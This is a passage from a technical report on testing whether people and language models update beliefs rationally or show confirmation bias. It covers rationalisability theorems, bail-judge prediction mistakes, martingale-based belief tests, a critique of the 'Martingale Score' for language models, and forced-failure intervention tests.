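A record of choices can sometimes rule out an assumption of this kind, when no goal and bias it allows would produce those choices. But the record cannot confirm the assumption, because other combinations of goal and planner always fit too. To tell a confirmation bias from a fondness for A's maps, the observer needs independent information about what Nora wants. Experimenters get this information in the laboratory by setting the payoffs themselves.

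### Known goals and unknown information

An observer who knows a person's goal may still not know what information she had when she chose. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) study an observer who knows the payoffs but not the person's prior or the signals she received. They call a sequence of choices rationalisable if a Bayesian with some prior and some series of signals could make those choices while maximising her expected payoff.

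In their first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she invests in both and conditions turn out good, the project returns 4. Otherwise it returns nothing.

| Choices | Payoff in good conditions | Payoff in bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest, then pull out | −1 | −1 |
| Invest twice | 2 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling out can be rationalisable, even though not investing would have been better whether conditions were good or bad. Suppose the executive is 90% sure of good conditions before the first round. Investing twice then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, so she invests. If bad news reduces her confidence to 10%, continuing has an expected payoff of −1.6, and she is right to pull out and lose only 1. Her choices are therefore not evidence of a bias.

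Rational choice limits the share of a large population that can invest and then pull out. Suppose many executives face the same payoffs, receive their information independently, and all invest in the first round. A share g of them then pull out and lose 1 each, while the rest gain at most 2 each. Their average payoff is therefore at most −g + 2(1 − g), or 2 − 3g. Each could have received 0 by staying out, so if they chose rationally, their average payoff should be at least 0, which requires g to be at most 2/3. Including executives who never invest does not raise this limit, because their payoffs of 0 do not offset the others' losses.

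The limit of 2/3 is reachable. Suppose one project in three has good conditions, and executives find out which kind they have only after the first round. Investing has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as staying out. It is therefore rational for all of them to invest, and two-thirds then pull out.

The calculation holds only if the executives have independent information. If they all read the same optimistic forecast and later the same correction, they could all rationally invest and then pull out. So an observer who sees 90% of the investors in a market reverse course in the same month cannot conclude that they were irrational.

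### Finding choices that no information explains

De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an observer can show that a sequence of choices is not rationalisable by finding one deviation rule, without checking every possible prior and every possible series of signals. A deviation rule is advice of the form "whenever you would do this, do that instead", which the person could follow without any further information.

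The advice can depend on what the person is about to do now, but not on what she would do later. "Don't invest if you are going to pull out" is not a valid rule for the executive, because when she first invests, she doesn't know whether she will pull out. "Never invest" is valid, but it would harm an executive who went on to invest twice in good conditions. No valid rule improves on investing and pulling out without doing harm in some other case, which is why her choices are rationalisable.

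De Oliveira and Lamba's second example does contain an inexplicable choice. A firm can bet on technology X or Y, and receives 5 if it picks the better one and 3 otherwise. It can also wait and bet later, but then its payoff is multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

Waiting pays at most 5δ, even if the firm later learns the truth. Betting at once pays at least 3, so waiting makes no sense if δ is below 3/5. A coin toss raises this threshold. If the firm immediately bets on the result of a toss, it receives 4 on average whichever technology is better, so waiting is inexplicable whenever 5δ is less than 4, or δ is below 4/5.

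If δ is at least 4/5, waiting is rational for a firm that thinks the two technologies equally likely to be better and expects to learn the truth. An observer who doesn't know δ but assumes the firm is rational can learn about its goals from its choice. If the firm waits, the observer can infer that δ is at least 4/5.

De Oliveira and Lamba also calculate the largest share of firms that can rationally wait and then choose X. It is 3 − 2/δ, which is 50% when δ is 0.8 and about 78% when δ is 0.9. Their introduction presents the same formula as a limit on waiting in general. This seems to be a slip, because once δ reaches 0.8, every firm could rationally wait if it thought the two technologies equally likely and expected to learn the truth.

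They prove three theorems of this kind, which differ in the data available to the observer.

| Theorem | Data | The choices are not rationalisable if some deviation rule... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person's sequence of choices | improves on that sequence in every state of the world, and never does worse than any other sequence |
| 2 | How often a population combines each sequence with each state | raises the population's average payoff |
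| 3 | How often a population chooses each sequence | raises the average payoff even if each sequence occurred in the state where the rule helps it least |

Knowing the states can reveal mistakes that the choices alone do not. Suppose 60% of the executives invest and pull out, and 40% invest twice. The choices alone are rationalisable, because 60% is below the limit of two-thirds. Suppose the observer also learns that a quarter of those who invested twice faced bad conditions. The average payoff was then −0.6 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.2. No information could have made these choices rational, because the executives would have done better by never investing.

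All three theorems require the observer to know the payoffs, including the person's attitude to risk. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion never makes a rationalisable sequence inexplicable, but can make an inexplicable one rationalisable. A very cautious firm values a coin toss between 5 and 3 at little more than 3. It could therefore rationally wait with δ = 0.7 if it expected to learn the truth and receive a guaranteed 3.5. An observer who underestimated the firm's caution would call this choice irrational.

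The theorems also assume that the person's choices do not affect what she learns. This doesn't hold for Nora, who learns only about the app she opens. De Oliveira and Lamba say that Makris and Renou have since extended the single-person theorem to such cases, but that nobody has yet done the same for the two population theorems.

Even when the theorem for a single person applies, it reveals little about how she updates her beliefs. De Oliveira and Lamba note that someone who violates Bayes' rule could produce the same set of sequences as a Bayesian, as long as the two agree on which states are impossible. The executive who pulled out may have overreacted to a little good news and then to a little bad news, even if the theorem shows that a Bayesian could have made the same choices.

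### People who share their information

An observer who compares people with the same information needs to know less about their preferences. Deb and Renou (2021) consider several people who each choose repeatedly between two options. The right option depends on an unknown state with two possible values, and everyone sees the same evidence about it. The observer doesn't know the evidence, the people's prior, or how much each person minds each kind of error.

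In their example, two employers read the same six job applications and decide whom to interview.

| Applicant | Invited by |
|---|---|
| Man 1 | Both employers |
| Man 2 | Employer 1 only |
| Man 3 | Neither |
| Woman 1 | Neither |
| Woman 2 | Employer 2 only |
| Woman 3 | Both employers |

Each employer invites an applicant if the probability that the applicant is productive exceeds the employer's own threshold. Employer 1 invites Man 2 but not Woman 2, so the employers' shared estimate of that probability must be higher for Man 2. Employer 2 invites Woman 2 but not Man 2, which requires the reverse, so no shared estimate fits both employers' choices. Deb and Renou prove that this kind of crossing, in which two people make opposite choices on two occasions and both switch, is the only pattern inconsistent with their model.

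The crossing disappears if the observer looks at the men and women separately. The employers could therefore share their beliefs but apply different thresholds to men and women. Employer 2 must be stricter than Employer 1 towards men and more lenient towards women. This is evidence that at least one of them treats the sexes differently, but the observer cannot tell which, because either could be using a single threshold for everyone.

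The argument does not use Bayes' rule, and Deb and Renou conclude that Bayesian updating is untestable in their setting. Any series of beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 could belong to a Bayesian who saw suitable evidence. Suppose two people's shared belief rises from 50% to 80%. A signal four times as likely in one state as in the other would justify the change. If their belief then falls to 20%, a signal sixteen times as likely in the opposite state would justify that too. The observer never sees the signals, so cannot tell whether they were that strong.

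A crossing can therefore show that people hold different beliefs or that their thresholds have changed, but not that they formed shared beliefs badly. If Nora and a friend read the same forecasts and made the same excuses for app A, their choices would pass the test.

The test also assumes that people share their information. If each person may have private evidence, the model can explain any pattern of choices. Deb and Renou examine an intermediate case, in which each new piece of evidence points the same way for everyone but may convince some people more than others. In this case, the model still cannot explain a crossing between two consecutive occasions if the state never changes, but it can explain any pattern of choices if the state can change.

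### The mix of updating rules in a population

An observer who knows something about the evidence people received can learn more about how they update their beliefs. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, show how to do this for a population that shares a prior about a single event. The observer sees the distribution of people's later beliefs, not their choices, and does not know exactly what information they received.

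In Epstein and Patel's model, a number κ describes how each person updates her beliefs. A person with κ = 0 is Bayesian. If κ is between 0 and 1, she updates correctly with probability 1 − κ and otherwise keeps her prior, so she underreacts to evidence. If κ is negative, she abandons her prior more often than a Bayesian would, which Epstein and Patel interpret as overreaction.

Suppose the observer doesn't know which news people saw, but is confident that it would have changed the beliefs of at least 80% of Bayesians. Only 40% of people changed their beliefs. If the average κ in the population is k, at least 80% × (1 − k) of people should have changed their beliefs. Since only 40% did, k must be at least 0.5, so the population underreacts on average.

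The data restrict only this average. If half the population are Bayesians and the other half ignore all evidence, their beliefs can have the same distribution as those of a population in which everyone has κ = 0.5. The observer can therefore detect an average bias but cannot tell whether everyone has a moderate bias or a few people have a severe one.

The result also depends on the observer being right about how the news would affect Bayesians. If it might have moved only 40% of them, the same data would be compatible with no bias. None of these rules treats welcome evidence differently from unwelcome evidence, so this application does not test for confirmation bias. Epstein and Patel note that their method could in principle accommodate other rules.

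### Partial records of outcomes

Many records contain the outcomes of some choices but not others. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. The record later shows whether a released defendant appeared, but not whether a detained defendant would have.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) examines whether such a record can reveal systematic prediction mistakes. The observer sees the written facts of each case but doesn't know how much the judge minds detaining someone unnecessarily. The judge may also have learned something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down. Rambachan says a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of allowed preferences and private information could explain her decisions, given beliefs that match the known outcomes.

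The test needs two assumptions:

- **Some recorded facts do not affect the judge's preferences.** For example, a defendant's history of missed court dates may change how likely he seems to appear, but not how bad the judge thinks it would be to detain him unnecessarily.
- **The observer can put limits on the missing outcomes.** Without any limits, the judge might have had perfect private information and detained only people who would have failed to appear.

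If a judge's preferences could depend on every recorded fact about a defendant, a judge who seemed too harsh on one group might just mind detaining its members less. Rambachan proves that her decisions could then be explained by her preferences alone, as long as the detained members of each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones.

Comparing judges can limit what the missing outcomes could be. In New York City, judges are assigned to defendants almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95% of the defendants who have never missed a court date, and 10% of those she releases fail to appear. Those who fail to appear make up 9.5% of the whole group. Even if the 5% she detained would all have failed to appear, the group's rate would be only 14.5%.

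Suppose a strict judge sees a similar group and releases 60% of it, and 5% of those she releases fail to appear. Those who fail to appear are 3% of the whole group. At most 14.5% of the group would fail to appear if everyone were released, so the people she detained can account for at most the remaining 11.5 percentage points. They are 40% of the group, so at most 11.5/40, or 29%, of them would have failed to appear.

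Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed court dates before, and 35% of them fail to appear. If she weighs failures to appear against detention the same way for both groups, she should detain people above a single threshold of risk. In each group, the average risk must then be at or below the threshold among those she releases, and at or above it among those she detains. But her threshold cannot be both at least 35% and at most 29%. Whatever she learned in the courtroom, she could have done better by detaining more people with missed dates and releasing more people without them.

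Rambachan applied this test to decisions made by individual New York City judges between 2008 and 2013, comparing defendants who shared the characteristics that might affect a judge's preferences, such as race. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between defendants whose records predicted very low risk and those whose records predicted very high risk.

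The 20% figure is a lower bound because a judge can make mistakes without producing a contradiction like the one above. But it still depends on the assumption about preferences. If a judge releases some high-risk defendants because they would lose their jobs if detained, and the observer assumes that employment does not affect her preferences, the test may count her compassion as a prediction mistake. Rambachan therefore repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions about which facts affect preferences, and still found judges whose decisions did not fit any preferences those assumptions allowed.

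The underreaction Rambachan found may not be confirmation bias. A judge might form an early impression of a defendant and discount a record that contradicts it, or she might not read the record closely. Either would make her respond too little to differences in risk, and Rambachan does not try to separate the two.

He also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made these mistakes. He measured the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst case that the missing outcomes allowed. When the algorithm decided only the cases of defendants with the highest or lowest predicted risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, and up to 20% better. Letting it decide all of these judges' cases made the results up to 25% worse under some weightings. Judges who make systematic mistakes may therefore still have useful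 information about defendants with intermediate risk, and an observer would lose that information by overriding every decision after detecting a bias.

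## Testing for bias with stated beliefs

Choices reveal little about how far a person's beliefs move. Suppose Nora always opens whichever of two apps, A or B, she thinks is more accurate. She keeps opening A if she goes from 55% to 95% sure of it, but switches to B if she goes from 51% to 49%. An observer who asks her every Sunday how sure she is that A is more accurate can record the size of each change, without needing to know her goals or how she turns beliefs into choices. Bayes' rule limits how an unbiased person's answers can move on average, so the observer can look for a bias without knowing what evidence she saw or which app is more accurate.

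### The martingale property

Suppose Nora is 60% sure that A is better and is about to read a reviewer's verdict. He recommends A 80% of the time if A is better and 30% of the time if B is.

- He recommends A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Nora's belief then rises to 0.48/0.60, or 80%.
- He recommends B with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Her belief then falls to 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

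Her expected belief after reading the verdict is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as her current belief. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the verdict to get each new belief, and averaging multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel. This leaves 0.48 + 0.12, or 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2), where 0.8 and 0.2 are the chances of the two verdicts if A is better. Those chances always sum to one, so the average always equals the prior.

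Under the martingale property, a Bayesian can expect to change her mind but not in a particular direction, because she should already have made any change she could predict.

Suppose Nora discounts unwelcome verdicts, so her belief falls only to 50% when the reviewer recommends B. Her expected belief is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68. An observer who saw many people start at 60% and rise to 68% on average could suspect a bias without reading the reviews.

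### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this property into a test. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the person's stated probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 when she is 50% sure and zero when she is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

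| Verdict | Probability | New belief | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Recommends B | 40% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 60% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If Nora's belief falls only to 50% when he recommends B, her average movement is 0.028 and her average fall in uncertainty is 0.044, so she becomes more certain than her changes in belief justify.

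If her belief goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). For a Bayesian, p − q averages zero, so the whole expression does too, which proves the equality. Movement is larger than the fall in uncertainty when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, and smaller when they tend to drift away from it. When p is exactly 50%, the expression is zero whatever q is, so the test can't detect any error in that step.

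The observer has to ask Nora about something that is either true or false. If the observer asks how often A is right, her answer is an estimate of a rate, and p(1 − p) no longer measures her uncertainty about that rate. The observer would also have to ask how unsure she is of her estimate.

A single record can contain too much movement for a Bayesian, but not too little. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, or about thirteen swings between 30% and 70%. To show why low movement is possible, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without one. Each day without a gaffe raises a Bayesian's confidence in him by about half a percentage point. If he wins, her belief has climbed from 50% to 100% with a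 total movement of about 0.003. In the other half of campaigns, a gaffe takes her belief to zero in one large step, which brings the average movement back to 0.25. A Bayesian who has had no bad news can therefore show steadily growing confidence that looks like confirmation bias.

The practical test therefore averages the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty over many changes of belief, from many people or about many questions, and checks whether that average is too far from zero to be chance. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that the equality holds between any two dates, however the evidence arises. The observer therefore need not record every change, and the equality applies to Nora even though her choices determine what she learns.

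### What each bias does to the balance

Augenblick and Rabin work out the effects of four biases in a simple model. They treat confirmation bias as giving too much weight to the prior, whereas Rabin's earlier model with Schrag treats it as misreading evidence.

| Bias | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty | Movement compared with a Bayesian's | Fall in uncertainty compared with a Bayesian's |
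|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias: too much weight on the prior | Too little | Smaller | Larger |
| Underreaction: too little weight on new evidence | Too little | Smaller | Smaller |
| Base-rate neglect: too little weight on the prior | Too much | Larger | Smaller |
| Overreaction: too much weight on new evidence | Too much | Larger | Larger |

Over a long series of signals, the results for confirmation bias and base-rate neglect hold only if the bias is strong enough.

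An observer who has only stated beliefs can fill in only the first column of results. If Nora's beliefs move too little, she could therefore be clinging to her opinion of A, or responding weakly to all evidence, welcome or not. To tell these explanations apart, the observer needs to know what a Bayesian would have believed after seeing the same evidence. Biases can also cancel in an average if some people overreact and others underreact.

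### Forecasters, baseball and betting

In the 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three datasets. In the first, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event also tended to show a lot of movement on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable trait.

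Random error in the reports cannot easily explain the 20% excess. Error creates movement because if a person's belief stays at 60% but she reports 63% one week and 58% the next, she seems to have changed her mind. But the effect was small in Augenblick and Rabin's simulation. When reports of a true belief of 50% mostly fell between 40% and 60%, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 8%. To produce an excess of 20%, the reports would have to range over nearly 50 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 5% or less also had little effect, and the direction of that effect varied.

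The second set came from an algorithm that estimates the home team's chance of winning throughout a baseball game. Its probabilities moved slightly too little. The third set consisted of prices on the betting exchange Betfair. Their movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The forecasters' result therefore suggests that they did not show confirmation bias, at least on average. But they kept updating their forecasts, and most of them had little stake in the world events they were forecasting, so they may not behave like someone defending her own choice of app.

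### How a biased person can pass

Suppose Nora never reads reviews of A. Her beliefs still satisfy the equality, because they match those of a Bayesian who had no reviews to read. Augenblick and Rabin consider this reasonable in some cases, since a person can miss evidence without reasoning badly. It also means that the test does not detect biased search, though it can detect selective disregard of evidence. If Nora reads the review and ignores it only when it recommends B, her expected belief rises from 60% to 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 72%.

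The Pólya example is more troubling. Both apps always fail, but Nora perceives successes exactly as often as she expects to. Her expected next estimate therefore always equals her current one, so no test of the martingale property can detect her bias.

If the true answer becomes known, the observer can add it to the end of her record, as Augenblick and Rabin suggest. In the Pólya example the true answer is zero, so the final step is always downwards. Adding this step exposes the error, but it requires the ground truth, which the test was meant to avoid using.

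### How a Bayesian can fail

The opposite mistake is to call a Bayesian biased. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) shows that when there are finitely many possibilities, a Bayesian could hold almost any beliefs if the observer makes no assumptions about what evidence she expected. The only requirement is that her average later belief gives no probability to anything her prior ruled out completely.

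In Molavi's example, everyone starts 50% sure of a claim, such as that A is the better app. A quarter of them then become 80% sure and the rest become certain, so the average belief rises from 50% to 95%. This looks like a clear violation of the martingale property.

Yet all of them could be Bayesians. Suppose each had expected one of three reports:

- With probability 31%, a favourable report that would make her 80% sure.
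- With probability 25%, a conclusive report that would make her certain.
- With probability 44%, a report that would rule A out.

Her expected belief was then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.50, as Bayes' rule requires. But the third report never arrives. A quarter of the people get the first report, three quarters get the second, and each applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she reads. Their mistake was to think they might get the third report, which would have been bad news. Similarly, Nora may treat a lukewarm review of A as good news because she thinks reviewers are usually hostile to it.

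How much the observer can reject depends on what they assume the person knows about her evidence. Molavi contrasts the result with a stricter condition by Shmaya and Yariv, which assumes she knows at least which signals can occur.

| What the person knows about the possible signals | What no Bayesian who starts at 50% could do |
|---|---|
| Possibly nothing | Nothing: any later beliefs are possible |
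| Which ones can occur | Belong to a group in which every belief rises, or every belief falls |
| How often each one occurs | Belong to a group whose average belief moves away from 50% |

Only the last row gives the martingale property, so someone who fails a test of it may have updated badly, or updated correctly but with false expectations about the evidence. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) concludes that many updating rules that seem to violate Bayes' rule are observationally equivalent to following it with a mistaken model of the evidence.

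One remedy is to ask people for those expectations. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), Bohren and Hauser study observers who also record people's forecasts of their own later beliefs. In the example, such an observer would learn that everyone thought they had a 44% chance of ruling out A. The beliefs they forecast averaged 50%, so the error was in what they expected. If they had forecast that they would become surer of A whatever the report said, the error would have been in how they planned to update.

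### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the martingale property with a regression. They applied it to language models, not people. For each question, they recorded a belief before some reasoning and a belief after it, and fitted the line

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. M is zero if the prior belief does not predict the direction of the change. If M is 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% moves 6 percentage points further up than one that starts at 20%. For example, the first might rise by 3 points and the second fall by 3. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment and use it as a statistical measure of confirmation bias.

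They used questions from three domains. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. In the third domain, the model acted as chair of a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. He and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some runs had no special prompt, others had a prompt to think critically and consider being wrong, and some had a prompt to argue only for the existing belief.

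With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaging He and colleagues' scores over the six models gives the following.

| Domain | No special prompt | Think critically | Argue only for the existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Paper review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate. If the slope were 0.05 at each of ten steps, two beliefs that started at 40% and 60% would end at about 34% and 66%.

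The last column is a useful check, because a model that follows an instruction to defend its existing belief should become entrenched. The score rose clearly in forecasting and hardly at all on r/ChangeMyView. It fell in paper review, and the only three negative scores of the 54 came from models given this instruction. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper review with step-by-step reasoning, but the 18 scores average 0.057. The reported figure matches their average with the minus signs dropped.

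In forecasting, 12 of debate's 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 were positive, and one reached 0.25.

### Whose beliefs the score measures

He and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to read the models' reasoning and assign a probability to each step. They did not ask the models themselves for probabilities, because a model's reported confidence is often unreliable.

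The judge is instructed to give its own belief after each step, as an independent observer, not the belief that the reasoning expresses. It also gives a probability before the first step, when it has only the question. A positive score could therefore mean that the model being tested argues for its initial opinion, or that the judge, GPT-4o, finds arguments for its own initial opinion more convincing.

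The judge also receives all the steps together, with an instruction to consider only the current and earlier ones at each point. If later steps influence its early answers even slightly, the recorded prior moves towards the final belief. Questions with a high final belief then seem to start a little higher, which produces a positive slope even without entrenchment.

He and colleagues checked the judge against other models and two people. The correlations with GPT-4o's probabilities ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, though one person rated only 20 problems and the other only 18. This shows that the judges broadly agree on how likely a claim is. But the score depends on changes of a few percentage points, and judges who broadly agree can still disagree about changes that small.

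### The link to accuracy

Forecasting questions eventually have answers, so He and colleagues could compare Martingale Scores with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, combinations of model and prompt with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 had Brier scores above it.

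This is some evidence that the score measures a real fault in reasoning, but He and colleagues call the relationship causal, which their data don't establish. They compared different models and prompts, which may differ in other ways that affect accuracy, and statistical controls remove only some of those differences. They acknowledge that they did not establish the link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable.

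### Entrenchment or a cautious first answer?

The following example was invented for this report. Ines says that each of 100 events has a 70% chance of happening, and 90 of them happen. She says that each of another 100 has a 30% chance, and 10 happen. She then learns which events happened and moves every belief to 100% or 0%.

| Ines's first answer | Average belief after learning the truth | Average change |
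|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| 30% | 10% | −20 points |

Ines's first answers are 40 points apart, and the average changes are also 40 points apart, so the slope is 1.0, about ten times the average score on r/ChangeMyView. Yet she responded fully to the evidence. Her only fault was making her first answers too cautious. If she had said 90% and 10%, the slope would have been zero.

The test therefore jointly checks whether a person updates correctly and whether her prior is calibrated, meaning that events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Molavi proves that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality only for people whose expectations about the evidence are correct, but He et al. cite Molavi for the claim without this condition.

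A small error in calibration can produce scores of the size that He and colleagues found. If 71% of the events that Ines calls 70% likely happen, and 29% of those she calls 30% likely, her slope after she learns the truth is 0.05. A language model's first response may be similarly cautious, and its later steps may move it toward a conclusion that the information it already had supported. He and colleagues found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, which fits this explanation. However, high-scoring combinations were less accurate, which fits entrenchment better. On r/ChangeMyView, nobody can check whether the first beliefs were calibrated, because the questions have no agreed answers.

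Augenblick and Rabin's test has the same limitation. Ines's average movement is 0.13 and her uncertainty falls by 0.21, so she seems to have moved too little. Someone who says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time, seems to move too much when she learns the truth. Her Martingale Score is −0.5 and her movement is nearly three times the fall in her uncertainty. Some of the 20% excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters could therefore reflect overconfident early forecasts, even if the forecasters responded correctly to the news.

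### When error hides entrenchment

Random error in the recorded prior lowers the score. If the observer records Nora's belief as too high one week and accurately the next, her belief seems to fall. If the first record was too low, it seems to rise. The error therefore links high recorded priors with falls and low ones with rises, whatever she really believes.

Suppose half of a person's beliefs start at 70% and rise by 1 point, while the other half start at 30% and fall by 1 point. The true slope is 0.05. Now suppose the observer records each prior 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal probability, but records the later beliefs correctly.

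| True prior | Recorded prior | Later belief | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| 70% | 65% | 71% | +6 points |
| 30% | 35% | 29% | −6 points |
| 30% | 25% | 29% | +4 points |

The slope of a line through these four records is about −0.01, so the entrenchment has disappeared. In general, error completely hides a positive slope once the variance of the error reaches M times the variance of the true priors. Unlike a badly calibrated prior, this kind of error cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, though some of the true slopes might be larger. It also makes a score near zero weak evidence that someone is unbiased.

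Error has a similar effect on Augenblick and Rabin's test. It adds movement, while confirmation bias leaves too little, so the two can cancel.

If the errors in different weeks are independent, the observer can correct for them with an earlier record. Nora's answer from two weeks ago helps predict her true belief last week but is unrelated to last week's recording error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this method, which statisticians call instrumental variables, to test whether AI agents' belief changes are predictable. The correction is only approximate near 0% and 100%, because a recorded belief there can err in only one direction.

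### Recovering beliefs from choices

Without stated beliefs, an observer can't use these tests to tell from Nora's log whether her beliefs moved too much or too little. If she always opens the app she thinks is better, each choice shows only which side of 50% her belief is on. If she chooses A and then B, her belief that A is better could have fallen from 51% to 49%, a movement of 0.0004, or from 95% to 5%, a movement of 0.81.

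If she is a Thompson sampler, her choices contain more information, because the probability that she opens A equals her probability that A is better. But the observer sees only one choice each morning. If she is 50% sure of A for 25 mornings, the share on which she opens it will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That is twice the error that hid the entrenchment in the last example, and even that estimate requires her belief to stay constant for all 25 mornings. Grouping more mornings reduces the error but averages over the changes that the observer wants to measure.

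The observer could learn more by offering Nora bets at different odds. If she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A proves better, but refuses to pay 70, she probably puts the chance that A is better between 60% and 70%. This assumes that she doesn't mind the risk and that a dollar matters to her equally whichever app wins. But Molavi proves that even choices that reveal a person's beliefs perfectly would not show whether she follows Bayes' rule, unless the observer also knows something about the evidence she expected.

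## Interventions that reveal a bias

Tests of stated beliefs go wrong when the observer doesn't know what evidence Nora saw, a problem the observer can avoid by controlling the evidence. Suppose two explanations fit her log. In the first, app A is right on 80% of days and she reads the results correctly. In the second, A is right on 50% of days and she misreads 60% of its failures as successes. She perceives a success on 80% of days in both cases, so her choices follow the same distribution.

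Now the observer alters the forecast on Nora's screen so that A is wrong every morning for a week. If she reads results correctly, she perceives no successes. If she misreads 60% of failures as successes, she perceives about four, and her opinion of A falls more slowly. The observer could not separate these explanations by watching alone, because the unbiased one fitted the log if the observer assumed a suitable success rate for A. During the test week, the rate is zero under both explanations, so the observer can no longer adjust it to fit her choices.

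### The zero-reward test

Biechy and colleagues use this idea to detect belief-dependent distortion, in which a person misreads more failures the surer she is of an option. In the forced version of their test, the observer makes Nora use app A for several rounds in a row and makes every result a failure. If she picks A again once she can choose freely, the observer classifies her as biased.

Suppose her belief about A starts at Beta(5,1), so she expects A to be right on 83% of days. The table compares an unbiased person with one who reads every forced failure as a success.

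| Forced failures | Unbiased belief | Expected success rate | Biased belief | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(5,1) | 83% | Beta(5,1) | 83% |
| 1 | Beta(5,2) | 71% | Beta(6,1) | 86% |
| 2 | Beta(5,3) | 63% | Beta(7,1) | 88% |
| 3 | Beta(5,4) | 56% | Beta(8,1) | 89% |
| 4 | Beta(5,5) | 50% | Beta(9,1) | 90% |
| 16 | Beta(5,17) | 23% | Beta(21,1) | 95% |

With the distortion used in earlier examples (γ = 0.5, C = 1, p = 2), she has a 93% chance of misreading all of the first four failures. If the only alternative to A is an app about which she has a flat belief, she opens A with probability equal to its expected success rate. After four failures, the unbiased person opens A half the time and the biased person nine times in ten.

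The theorem says that, under a condition on the person's starting confidence, a long enough block of failures separates the two types almost completely. For a target error δ, it guarantees that the biased person's probability of picking A exceeds the unbiased person's by more than 1 − δ. The proof limits the probability of each of five events that could spoil the test:

- The biased person reads at least one forced failure correctly.
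- Her Thompson draw for A comes out low anyway.
- A competing option gets a draw high enough to beat A.
- The unbiased person's draw for A is still high.
- Her draw for the competitor is so low that A wins.

If each has a probability of at most δ/6, the gap is at least 1 − 5δ/6. A longer block makes the second and fourth events rarer, but it can't prevent the first, which depends on how confident the person was at the start and how strong her distortion is. For a starting belief of Beta(α,β), the probability of the first event is at most

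Cβ^p × [1/(α+β)^p + 1/(α+β+1)^p + 1/(α+β+2)^p + …]

For Beta(5,1) and p = 2, the sum in brackets is 0.18. With δ = 0.1, the theorem applies only if C is at most about 0.09. A person with C this low recognises no more than 9% of failures, even from an option she expects to fail. With C = 1, she would have to start at about Beta(60,1), which she would reach from a flat prior after perceiving 59 successes and no failures.

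To calculate how long the block should be, the observer also needs to know her current beliefs about all the options. An observer with only a log of choices would have to estimate those beliefs.

### Forcing choices or waiting for them

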